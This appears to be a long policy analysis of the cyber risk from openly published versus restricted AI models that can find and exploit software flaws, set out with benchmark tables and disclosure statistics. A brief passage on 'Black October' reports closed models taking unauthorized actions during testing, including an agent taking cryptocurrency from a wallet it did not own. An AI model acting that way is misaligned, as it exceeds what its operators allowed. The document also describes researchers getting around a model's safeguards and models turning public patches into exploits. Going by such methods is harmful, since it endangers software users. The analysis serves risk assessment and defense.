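For a model, the equivalent of p is the chance that attackers would soon have had something as good. Kapoor and colleagues' idea of marginal risk turns this into six questions for anyone who says that open weights are dangerous: who would misuse the model and how, how much of that harm already happens without open models, what defenses already exist, what open models add, how easily defenders could adapt, and what the answer assumes. Kapoor and colleagues applied the questions to seven earlier studies of misuse and found gaps in six of them, including Seger and colleagues' discussion of cyberattacks. They stressed that a study with gaps isn't necessarily wrong, but doesn't establish added risk on its own.

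Kapoor and colleagues then examined one cyber risk, the use of models to find vulnerabilities automatically. Attackers already had automatic testing tools and Metasploit, and in early 2024 the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had successfully automated the search with an open model. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low.

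They said this depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and investing in using them, and on the balance between attack and defense not shifting dramatically as models improved. By the summer of 2026 these were poor assumptions. Most defenders had no access to Mythos Preview, and Saxe was complaining that criminals had caught up with them.

The US government had already adopted the concept of marginal risk in 2024. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a report on open weights by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, called the marginal cyber risk unclear and likely to vary with the type of attack and "the preexisting capabilities of the cyber attackers in question". NTIA noted that hacking tools had been getting easier to obtain for years, so open models might only continue a trend. It expected open models to help attackers most, in the near term, with phishing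 and other ways of tricking people. It also doubted that every hacker would bother to learn a new tool when the old ones worked.

The answer depends heavily on the comparison an analyst chooses. GLM-5.2 was a modest step beyond the best earlier open model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It solved 39% of CAISI's set of difficult hacking puzzles, against an estimated 32% for V4-Pro, and an analyst could reasonably call that a small marginal risk. But if each of ten successive releases is 10% more useful to attackers than the one before, the last is about 2.6 times as useful as the starting model, though no single developer has added much. Comparing a release with the previous model is right for judging one company's decision, but it is little help in judging the combined effect of many such decisions.

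Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledged that their questions don't settle whether to release a model, because they leave out the benefits.

### How far open models trail

Substitution has become easier to measure since 2024, because government testers now give open and closed models the same tasks. AISI used 70 short exercises in skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, ranging from those a technically minded novice could solve to those that need an expert. It also used a simulated company network in which a model has to carry out a full 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. For both tests, AISI asked which earlier closed model the open one resembled in performance, and how much earlier that closed model had come out.

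CAISI used different tests and reached a similar answer. Epoch AI, a research group, does the same for general ability rather than hacking.

| Comparison | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, AISI's short exercises | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, AISI's simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, CAISI's hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
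| DeepSeek V4-Pro, AISI's short exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Best open models since January 2026, Epoch AI's general index | varies | 4 months on average |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has since narrowed. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than exercises. It also did little to bring out the open models' full abilities, so it may have slightly understated them.

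A lag in months can hide a large difference in ability when the leading models improve suddenly. CAISI's scores from July 2026 show how far ahead the restricted model was:

| | Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 71% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | 57% | 66% |

In early July, GLM-5.2 could not adequately replace Mythos Preview for writing exploits. AISI cautioned that its estimate came from matching models released up to February and didn't predict whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

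Z.ai's GLM-5.3 apparently repeated much of the advance made by Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and its weights were published between four and five months after Anthropic's announcement. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, close to the 57% that CAISI reported for Mythos Preview. Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately, but their scores for GLM-5.2 differed by only three points, so the comparison is probably fair. It is narrow, though, because all 41 flaws in ExploitBench are in one component of the Chrome browser, and the model is given both the flaw and its patch. Since GLM-5.3 specialized in vulnerability work, a wider set of tests might well show a longer lag.

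CAISI and AISI measure what models can do in the laboratory. Lbath and colleagues studied documented uses of models on real software. They reduced more than 50,000 sources to 128 dated steps, which two members of the team checked, and rated each system by how much of the work it left to a human. By October 2025, months before Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, agents could find, confirm and patch real vulnerabilities on a given target without human help. Open-weight models became comparably independent at finding and confirming flaws within months. Lbath and colleagues report no similar catch-up in patching, the task on which they have the least evidence.

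This order of arrival is a little worrying, because attackers need to find and confirm flaws but don't need to patch them. However, a system can rate highly if its results are mostly correct, no matter how many flaws it misses. An open model that finds three real flaws could get the same rating as a closed one that finds 300, so an open model that works as independently as a closed one may still find far fewer flaws.

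### The order of June 2026

The American government tested the value of denying access, probably without meaning to, in the summer of 2026. On June 9 Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for selected security partners. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. On June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

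The order, a letter from the Commerce Department, required Anthropic to get a license before supplying the models to any foreign person. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the order as legally novel. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, and a bill to give the department power over remote access was still before Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

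Researchers at Amazon had prompted the alarm by finding a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the method got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic gave the same work to other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. On that evidence, the marginal risk of what Amazon found was close to zero. Anthropic was defending its own product, but CyberScoop also reported that the capabilities were by all accounts not cutting-edge.

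CyberScoop says that officials were worried about more than the demonstration. Amazon's report had convinced them that people would soon break the safeguards completely and reach the abilities that Anthropic itself had called dangerous. No substitute for those abilities was freely available in June. Testers had not found a way to unlock them, so the order guarded against a complete failure of the safeguards that had not yet happened.

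Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* reports that Z.ai began to roll out GLM-5.2 the day after the order. Z.ai released the weights on June 16. Training such a model takes much longer than a day, so the order can't have caused the release, but it left users around the world without Anthropic's newest models in the week that a free Chinese one arrived. Z.ai reportedly trained GLM-5.2 entirely on Chinese-made Huawei chips, so American export rules could do little to restrict either the model or the hardware behind it.

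On June 26 the government allowed approved American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic admitted that the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) noted that Mythos 5 came back only for approved American organizations, so foreign partners in Anthropic's defensive program waited longer.

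Vetted defenders thus lost at least two weeks with the strongest model, though Anthropic's older models stayed available. If open models trail by four to seven months, two weeks is between 7% and 12% of defenders' head start. Reviews before release also shorten that head start when defenders have to wait for them. An order President Trump signed in early June provides for voluntary government checks of up to 30 days. A 30-day check would use up between a seventh and a quarter of the head start, unless defenders get the model while the government is still testing it.

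### A substitute for whom

The Commerce Department justified its order partly by the risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Those services are the attackers most likely to have substitutes already. A state can steal a model, use a domestic one, or combine a mediocre model with good operators. Denying it one American product may inconvenience it and perhaps delay it by a few months.

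Petty criminals are in a different position, even though they can download the same open model, and AISI's two results for GLM-5.2 indicate why. The model was four months behind on short exercises, where a person could choose the task and use the answer, and nearly seven months behind on the simulated network, where it had to plan and complete everything alone. On the network, it kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh of the 32 steps and then stalled. An experienced intruder could take over at that point, but a beginner would be stuck. AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked hacking skill or had lost track of a long task, but a beginner couldn't make up for either problem.

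The figures on rediscovery have the same limitation. Herr and colleagues find that other people rediscover 15% to 20% of severe flaws within a year, but those people are mostly capable researchers. Someone who cannot find or exploit flaws unaided gains nothing from a stranger's private rediscovery, and has to wait for a notice, exploit code or a model. In Rescorla's terms, capable attackers cause the private damage and those who have to wait cause the public damage. Publication may therefore make a great difference to the less capable group even when capable attackers already know about a flaw.

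Open models' low prices and easily removed safeguards shorten the wait for unskilled attackers. On exercises that both models solved every time, AISI estimated the average cost per task, at advertised prices, as $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28 cents for DeepSeek V4-Pro. That difference would matter to a small-time criminal but not to a state. CAISI switched off the closed models' filters before comparing abilities, but a criminal who uses a closed model has to get past them. A weaker open model that never refuses may already be more useful to that criminal than a stronger closed one, so the real lag may be shorter than the measured one. NTIA cites researchers who removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

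Other obstacles remain. NTIA observed that adapting a model for attacks is easiest for people who carry out attacks regularly, because they have the data to train it on and somewhere to practice. GLM-5.2 also needs expensive chips, which a criminal would have to rent.

Much of Commey's comparison of release policies depends on the differences between attackers, which also weaken the claim that withholding a model is pointless. The claim may be right for a skilled state, whatever any one developer does. For petty criminals, it holds only if another developer publishes an equivalent model. By Z.ai's figures, the exploit-writing score of its open models more than doubled in the ten weeks between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3, unskilled attackers would have had to wait for Moonshot, DeepSeek or another developer to release a model as good. Nobody knows how long that would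 have taken, and each of those companies could have defended its own release by saying that another was about to do the same.

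## What the first releases of cyber-capable models show

In 2026 two developers released models that are very good at attacking software. Starting in April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to organizations it had chosen. In August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 for everyone. The evidence on the restricted release is much better. Large software firms that got Mythos Preview disclosed far more flaws than before, and the number of their flaws that attackers exploited did not visibly change. For GLM-5.3, careful experiments show what an attacker could do, but the evidence of what attackers have done is only two months of scattered reports.

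### Who got Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing began on April 7, 2026, with twelve launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Cisco and the Linux Foundation. They could use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source code. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. It also admitted more than 40 other organizations without naming them. IBM joined in May, and on June 2 Anthropic added roughly 150 more organizations in over 15 countries.

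Independent researchers, who find many of the flaws in these firms' products and report them for bounties, did not get the model. Chinese and Russian firms could not get it either, because Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from those countries from using any of its models. That exclusion is the basis of *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, a November 2026 paper by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London, because firms that could never have joined are a useful comparison for those that did.

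Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms, the launch partners and IBM, with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. If N is the number of vulnerabilities in a firm's products that became public in a given month, the model is

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × (1 if the firm has access to Mythos Preview, otherwise 0).

The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft always publishing more flaws than a small router maker. The month effect accounts for anything that affected every firm at once. The coefficient β is the extra growth in disclosures at firms with access, which Mosk estimated at 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, the Glasswing firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms'.

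### How large the increase was

The size of the increase depends on how one weighs the firms. Mosk's main estimate gives each of the 13 the same weight, including JPMorganChase, which had no public vulnerabilities at all in the data. An alternative method that gives more weight to firms with many flaws puts the increase at 3.1 times. In plain counts, the average Glasswing firm went from 29 vulnerabilities a month to 116. Google and Microsoft account for most of that:

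| Vulnerabilities per month | January 2024 to March 2026 | April and May 2026 | June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Apple | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle (not a launch partner) | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Tenda (Chinese router maker) | 42 | 49 | 30 |

Oracle's jump is larger than any in Mosk's treated group. Oracle may have been among the unnamed organizations that Anthropic admitted in June, or it may have used something else. Mosk therefore ended the period for all comparisons with other large non-Chinese firms in May. Over that period, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose only about 40% more than those of 26 such firms.

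Some of the increase may be due to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February 2026 and which Chinese firms were also barred from using. When Mosk allowed for a separate change at the Glasswing firms from that month, the estimated increase from Mythos Preview fell from 120% to about 63%, and another 57% dated from February. The lower figure probably understates Mythos Preview's effect, because the launch partners had already used it for several weeks before April, and the test counts those weeks under Opus 4.6.

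The Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison group in other ways. Five of them, led by the router makers Tenda and TOTOLINK, account for about two-thirds of the group's flaws. Outside bodies also issue many of the public records. One of them, VulDB, issued only 18 for Chinese products in July, down from 172 in April, before recovering in August. A dip like that makes the Glasswing firms look better than they were, but it can't explain much, because Chinese disclosures still rose overall, from 157 per month before the launch to 193 per month after it. As a check, Mosk also moved the launch date back by a year and found no effect. Leaving out any one Glasswing firm made little difference.

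High-impact flaws rose about two and a half times, more than any other type. AI most easily finds flaws that crash a program, because it can check a guess by running the program. But flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks, also doubled.

It is harder to say who found the vulnerabilities. The firms' own teams published 32 a month per firm, up from 4, which is about a third of the increase. Reports credited to outsiders rose from 18 to 54 and made up a larger share. Most of these outsiders had no access to Mythos Preview, although the category includes other companies' research teams and AI laboratories. The growth came mainly from people with no credited reports in 2024. The most likely explanation is newcomers using publicly available models. If so, much of the increase at Google and Microsoft would have happened without Project Glasswing.

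Established outside researchers reacted differently. Mosk followed 7,237 of them and found that after the program started, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, but roughly 2.5 times as many in other companies' software. They apparently switched because they expected the firms to find the flaws first. If that holds up, a restricted release gives some protection to software whose makers never got the model. The drop in reports is small in absolute terms, about one fewer flaw every two years for the researchers most affected, and part of it seems to continue a decline that began in 2025.

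### Whether fixing kept up

Finding flaws faster helps users only if someone fixes them. Mosk measured the time from report to fix for flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, had reported to vendors. These reports arrive steadily regardless of what a vendor's own teams find, so a vendor swamped by its own discoveries should take longer to fix the reported flaws. The Glasswing vendors became about 28% faster relative to others, with a margin of error from 54% faster to 13% slower. Linux distributions, which pass fixes on to users, also kept their pace, with half of their fixes still coming within a day.

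This is reasonable evidence that the flaws the firms disclosed did not create a backlog, but it leaves out the flaws they have not disclosed. According to Fasano and colleagues, Glasswing let trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Mosk's main estimate implies about 470 extra disclosures a month from the 13 firms, and at that rate publishing 10,000 would take 21 months. The backlog may clear sooner because more organizations took part, but the firms could be promptly fixing every flaw they announce while unannounced flaws accumulate. Mosk accepts this and suggests that the capacity to fix flaws may already be the bottleneck for those nobody has announced.

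Mosk, the strongest study of a defender-first release, also has no data on whether users installed the fixes. Installation was the slowest stage for React2Shell.

### The share exploited and the number exploited

The main question for advocates of a head start is whether attackers did less damage. Mosk dated attacks using CISA's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used and a larger one from VulnCheck. Before the Glasswing firms had access, attackers used 1.42% of the firms' flaws within a month of publication. Afterwards that share fell by 0.92 points relative to Chinese firms, a drop of about 65%. The share of zero-days, flaws that attackers were already using on the day of publication, fell by about 70%.

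These figures are easy to misread because the share of disclosed flaws that attackers use can fall without any drop in attacks. Suppose a firm discloses 1,000 flaws and attackers use 14 of them, or 1.4%. The next year it searches its code with a better model and discloses 2,200, and attackers again use 14. The share falls to 0.64%, but customers suffer as many attacks as before.

One can check how much of the fall this accounts for. If the number of exploited flaws stays the same while disclosures grow m times, the share falls by 1 − 1/m:

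| Growth in disclosures relative to Chinese firms | Fall in the share if the number exploited is unchanged |
|---|---|
| 2.2 times (every firm weighted equally) | 54% |
| 3.1 times (more weight to firms with many flaws) | 68% |
| Mosk's estimate of the actual fall | 65% |

The growth in disclosures is enough to explain the whole decline. The raw counts support this, since the Glasswing firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers used within three months, both before and after the launch. Mosk reaches the same conclusion and calls the effect dilution.

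The comparison with the 26 large non-Chinese firms is slightly more consistent with a real gain. In that comparison, the Glasswing firms' disclosures rose by about two-thirds, which alone should cut the share exploited within three months by 40%, but the share fell by 66%. If both figures are right, the number of exploited flaws fell by about 43%. Mosk's direct estimate is a fall of 34%, but the 95% range runs from a fall of 68% to a rise of 38%, so the number may not have fallen at all.

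The dispute over publication is mostly about n-days, the flaws that attackers take up after disclosure, because publishing more flaws could give attackers more to work with. For n-days, the estimate is a fall of 20%, with a range from a fall of 78% to a rise of 191%. Mosk's claim that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks is true of all flaws exploited within two or three months taken together, but not of n-days alone, where even a near-tripling would fit the data. Only five of the Glasswing firms' flaws from the launch period were first attacked within 90 days after disclosure, which is too few for a precise estimate.

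If a head start lets Google's engineers find flaws before spy agencies do, the agencies have fewer to exploit, and the number of zero-days in Google's products should eventually fall. The *share* of flaws that are zero-days falls even without this benefit. Vendors often learn of a zero-day because somebody noticed an attack, while nobody has noticed an attack using the flaws that engineers find by reading code. Adding thousands of those flaws lowers the share almost automatically. The number of zero-days did not change detectably, and it could hardly have done so yet. The Glasswing firms have about four zero-days a month between them, or 24 in six months. A 30% improvement would leave 17, and chance alone often moves a count of 24 by five in either direction. Most of the zero-days that attackers used last summer were also already in preparation before April.

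The added flaws looked as dangerous as the old ones on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, and people published exploit code for them at about the same rate as before, so the amount of public exploit code rose by about two-thirds. Yet attackers didn't use noticeably more flaws. Mosk's explanation is that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most profitable flaws available. If that is right, publishing twice as many flaws doesn't produce twice as many attacks. But the argument depends on skilled labor being scarce among attackers, and an open model that writes exploits would reduce that scarcity.

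The catalogs also count exploited flaws rather than attacks, so a flaw used against one ministry counts the same as a flaw used against 100,000 websites. The loss to users could have doubled or halved while the number of exploited flaws stayed at 6.5 a month.

Almost all of this evidence comes from a time when attackers had no comparable model to download. The counts of exploited flaws cover flaws published through May 2026 and follow each for at most 90 days, so the last observation falls on August 29, one day after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3.

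### Turning published fixes into attacks

Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, from June 2026, reports how well Mythos Preview could build exploits from fixes that are already public, which matters to anyone with unpatched software. The tests covered 18 recent security patches for Firefox and 21 for the Windows kernel. Working alone, the model built exploits for 8 of the Firefox patches. It also built 8 complete attacks on Windows, working from the compiled program because Microsoft does not publish the source code. With their safeguards switched off, Anthropic's public models could also do some of this, but less often.

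Anthropic acknowledged that a real campaign also requires finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection. But writing the exploit used to be the step that depended most on rare expertise, and on this evidence it no longer is.

In October, Epoch AI asked whether an open-weight model could do the same. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an attempt to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited means. Mozilla still publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before it ships them, and describes them as ordinary improvements. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (KIberblick, 2026), a German account of the full report, explains that GLM-5.3 received the current version of Firefox, a few simple tools and everything that was public on the day that version was released. After one instruction to look for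 fixes that had not yet shipped, it worked without help. Its goal was to build a web page that would take a file from the computer of any Firefox user who opened it.

GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12. Barth and colleagues had shown that an attacker could spot such fixes early, and Epoch AI has now shown that someone with $1,000 can probably also use them to build an attack.

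The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on Firefox in total, or about $17,000 per version. Part of that went to early trials and to building a realistic offline setting. A real attacker would not need to reconstruct what was public on some past date, so a newcomer's cost per version is somewhere between $1,000 and $17,000, and it falls with each further version. The team also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks on Chrome, and none worked. They warn that better instructions or a stronger open model might change that.

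Six out of six looks much better than Mythos Preview's 8 out of 18, but the two experiments asked for different things:

| | Anthropic, June 2026 | Epoch AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | GLM-5.3 (open weights) |
| Unit of success | An exploit for a particular patch | An attack on a release, using any pending fix |
| Firefox | 8 of 18 patches | 6 of 6 releases |
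| Other target | 8 of 21 Windows kernel patches | Chrome, no success |

An attacker who can choose among several fixes needs to succeed with only one. If the chances for each fix are independent, a model with a 44% chance per fix would succeed with at least one of five pending fixes about 95% of the time. A much weaker model, with an 11% chance per fix, would reach 90% if twenty were pending. Having many fixes pending at once therefore helps attackers who read them. Ament and colleagues advise developers not to publish several fixes at once if an attacker could combine the flaws.

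The six successes are also less independent than they look. All the attacks on the most recent versions needed the same unpublished flaw, besides the one the pending fix revealed. Epoch AI reported the unpublished flaw to Mozilla, which repaired it in Firefox 159 on October 27, and this should make similar attacks harder. The episode also slightly favors wide access. Outsiders using a publicly available model got a serious flaw repaired in a browser with 200 million users, as advocates of openness predict.

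Firefox and Chrome have already sped up to weekly updates, and the six Firefox versions were current for less than seven days on average. An attacker who starts on release day and needs two days has perhaps five days left, plus however long users take to install the next update. Ament and colleagues think fixes should stay private until they are ready to ship. That would help, but Anthropic's Windows result suggests that attackers can increasingly learn as much from the shipped program as from the source code, and hiding the source code doesn't protect users who are slow to update.

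Open weights may not have been essential. Ament and colleagues paid for GLM-5.3 by use, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused or blocked their work, which they had presented as a security exercise. A closed model with equally weak refusals would have served them as well until its developer noticed what they were doing. The experiment does show that someone without special access can now do this work cheaply, which was doubtful when Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April. Epoch AI makes no claim about the overall balance between attackers and defenders.

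### The attacks of autumn 2026

Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights after a two-week hold, and within two months security specialists were talking of "Black October". According to *'The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane'* (Lake, 2026), some of the events given that name were attacks by people using AI tools, and others were human error. Several involved closed models that took unauthorized actions while their developers or official testers were running them. In one case, an OpenAI research agent took cryptocurrency from a wallet it didn't own, though only on a test network where the currency had little value.

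The most important event of the month was the disclosure of php2shell, a pair of PHP flaws that Calif and Wiz had found. PHP runs an estimated 70% of websites, and the flaws were about ten years old. On October 21 CISA said that it had seen no exploitation. On October 26 it added the flaws to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities and gave federal agencies three days to fix them. Opponents of early publication fear this kind of exploitation soon after disclosure. The case isn't evidence against open weights, because Calif had used a closed model. It also doesn't show that attackers have become faster since GLM-5.3, because they had tried to exploit React2Shell within hours of its disclosure.

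Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI has made old flaws easier to find and exploit while defense has not sped up. Mosk's results support his claim about attacks but partly contradict his claim about defense. Large firms with access searched for flaws faster and fixed the ones they disclosed as quickly as before. Yang's claim about defense is better supported if he means the people who install patches.

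Criminals are using AI agents. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes how affiliates, freelancers who carry out attacks with a ransomware group's software, used AI to break into systems at the edge of company networks and steal data. They targeted an estimated 62 organizations, though the article does not establish how many were breached. The attacks were not autonomous, because a person approved the AI's steps. The case is relevant to open release only if the affiliates relied on an open model and could not have done as well with a hosted one, which is what Uren's hacker used.

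Catalogs of exploited flaws should be better evidence than individual stories, but so far they show little about the effect of GLM-5.3. Lbath and colleagues found that the time from disclosure to attack held steady in 2026, but most of their data for that year predates the release of the weights. The catalogs also record when someone noticed an attack, which can be long after it began. The zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras studied had gone on for most of a year before disclosure. If GLM-5.3 helped someone find a new zero-day in September, the catalogs may well not show it until the summer of 2027. N-day attacks surface sooner, so any effect on those should appear first.

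### Lambert's test

A few weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights in August, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. He reasoned that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold and there was little public evidence that much had changed. In his view, those who warned about open weights had in effect made a testable prediction of harms on a new scale, and he expected them to be wrong.

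After the October disclosures, Lambert (2026) revisited his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* and looked up what people had predicted. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Anthropic's announcement had said that the fallout could be severe if such capabilities spread. Lambert still largely stands by his view but admits that he is nervous about it, and he now thinks "fine" was the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent change in how companies handle software. He also points out that the Firefox attack is only one step, because a criminal would still have to get Firefox users to visit the page. But at $1,000 an attack, a thief who made an average of $1 from each visitor would need only 1,000 visitors before the next update to recover the cost.

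Making a claim that events can refute helps this debate, and the absence of a catastrophe is evidence against the most alarming forecasts. It is weaker evidence against the moderate ones. A 30% or 50% rise in attacks would matter a great deal to hospitals and small firms, and Mosk's figures show that half a year of catalog data on 13 large companies is too little to detect one. Lambert mentions a report that emergency responders are strained and interprets this as the system working, but it could equally be a sign that the system is near its limit.

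The larger difficulty is inferring from the August release what would have happened in April. Defenders had 143 days between the launch of Project Glasswing and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. By Commey's reasoning, if attackers had no substitute in that time, defenders who need a month on average to protect themselves had a 99% chance of finishing, and those who need nearly five months had a 62% chance. These figures rest on Commey's assumptions and leave out everyone who had no access. Even so, one would expect a calm September either if open weights are fairly harmless or if the head start worked. Nobody released Mythos Preview's weights in April, so Lambert's original claim can't be tested directly.

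### Why the two releases are not a controlled comparison

It is tempting to set the two releases side by side and ask which went better. Too much differs between them besides the openness of the weights:

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Chosen organizations, from April 7 | Anyone, from August 28 |
| Length of the record up to October 28 | Nearly seven months | Two months |
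| Evidence on defenders | Disclosures by 13 firms against 267 others | Z.ai's own count of the flaws it found |
| Evidence on attackers | Catalogs, mostly before attackers had a similar model | Laboratory tests and individual incidents |

The defenders' results are especially hard to compare. According to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026), the flaws Z.ai counted were spread over 269 projects, fewer than half had medium to high severity, and some were about 40 years old. Anthropic's figure of more than 10,000 includes only high and critical flaws, according to Mosk, and comes from dozens of organizations. Z.ai also did its bug-finding before it released the weights, so its results show what the model can do for defenders but not what the public did with it, which nobody has yet counted.

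By the summer, attackers and defenders could also buy access to other models: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Attackers could download GLM-5.2 as well from June 16. A rise in attacks in the autumn could come from any of these models, or from the many newly published flaws that the models found. If attacks don't rise, that could be because the same tools helped defenders.

The effects of open-weight models are also harder to study because no firms are left without access to compare against. Mosk could measure the effect of Mythos Preview because hundreds of firms couldn't get it. Everyone could download GLM-5.3 on the same day, including the Chinese firms in Mosk's comparison group. This makes the last month of Mosk's data slightly less reliable, since any Chinese firms that searched their code with GLM-5.3 in September would have narrowed the gap with the Glasswing firms.

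That flaw in the design could become a useful experiment. The Chinese router makers were barred from the best American models until August and then got a fairly similar one for free. If their disclosures rise sharply in the following months and those of firms that already had Mythos Preview do not, open weights will have helped defenders that the restricted release left out. This would matter beyond China, because criminals exploit flaws in Tenda and TOTOLINK products to build networks of hijacked devices, which they use against victims anywhere.

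A similar comparison might work for attackers. Open-weight models have so far succeeded with fixes in public source code, and Epoch AI has not tested them on programs whose code is secret. If GLM-5.3 is helping attackers with n-days, attacks should have risen after August mainly on open-source software with long gaps between the public fix and the release that includes it, and much less on closed software. The catalogs already have the dates needed for many flaws. Researchers will need to wait several months for enough attacks to come to light, and by then a stronger open model will probably have complicated the comparison again.

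## Where a published model differs from a published flaw

Researchers have studied published software flaws for more than twenty years but have studied published hacking models for only a few months. The older evidence is a good guide to models only where the two kinds of publication work in the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe offer a way to check this. They list the conditions under which publishing knowledge prevents more harm than it causes, and use the list to compare software flaws with viruses, door locks and nuclear engineering.

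### Five factors

Shevlane and Dafoe call their first factor "counterfactual possession", meaning whether people would have the knowledge anyway. Publication changes little for an attacker who would soon have worked out the same thing or heard it from another attacker. The second factor is whether people can absorb and apply the knowledge, which depends on how well they understand it and on what else they need, such as money or equipment. These two factors apply to both attackers and defenders. The other three concern the defense: how many more people would start working on a solution, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it would spread to everyone who needs it.

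Publication matters most to people who can use the knowledge but couldn't have produced it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and it depends on what is published. A vulnerability notice mostly helps people who can write exploits, while exploit code also helps beginners. Model weights help people who couldn't afford to train the model. In 2020 those people still needed expertise to do much with the weights, but they need less to use a model that can search code on its own after a short instruction.

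| | Vulnerability notice | Published exploit | Open weights of a model that can hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers have it anyway? | A few would | Skilled ones could write it | States soon would; petty criminals only if another developer publishes a similar model |
| Can attackers use it? | Only if they can write exploits | Almost anyone can | Anyone who can pay for computing, though beginners get stuck on long attacks |
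| Can defenders use it? | Yes, mostly once a patch exists | Yes, to test systems and write detection rules | Yes, if they have people to check and repair what it finds |
| Who works on a fix? | Usually one vendor | The same vendor | Every software owner, each on different flaws |
| Does a fix exist? | Usually | Usually, the same patch | For most flaws the model finds, but not for the model |
| Does the fix spread? | Slowly | Slowly | Slowly, and separately for each flaw |

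The case for release is stronger for models than for flaws in one respect, because someone denied a model is more likely to get an equivalent within a year than someone denied the details of a flaw was before AI. Back then, other people rediscovered perhaps 6% to 20% of flaws in a year, whereas open models have lately matched closed ones on hacking tests after four to seven months.

Shevlane and Dafoe would reject part of this argument, because the equivalent usually comes from another developer's release. They want researchers to disregard what others have published or will soon publish, and to ask what rule they would like the whole field to follow. Developers don't always reason this way. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates a model's cyber risk as "Limited" if the model causes no material shift toward attackers and doesn't materially expand the threat "relative to comparable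 open-weight models". That comparison leaves out the combined effect of many such releases.

It seems too strict to ignore models that others have already published when judging a single release, since withholding a model cannot protect anyone from an equivalent that is already available. Ignoring models that others may publish later is more reasonable, because otherwise every developer could justify its release by citing the next one's.

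### One flaw or every flaw

A vulnerability notice concerns one flaw in one product, and under coordinated disclosure the vendor has usually had weeks to write a patch before it is published. When a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has a list of the flaws that people will find using the model. Attackers and defenders start searching on the same day, unless the developer or its partners have searched beforehand.

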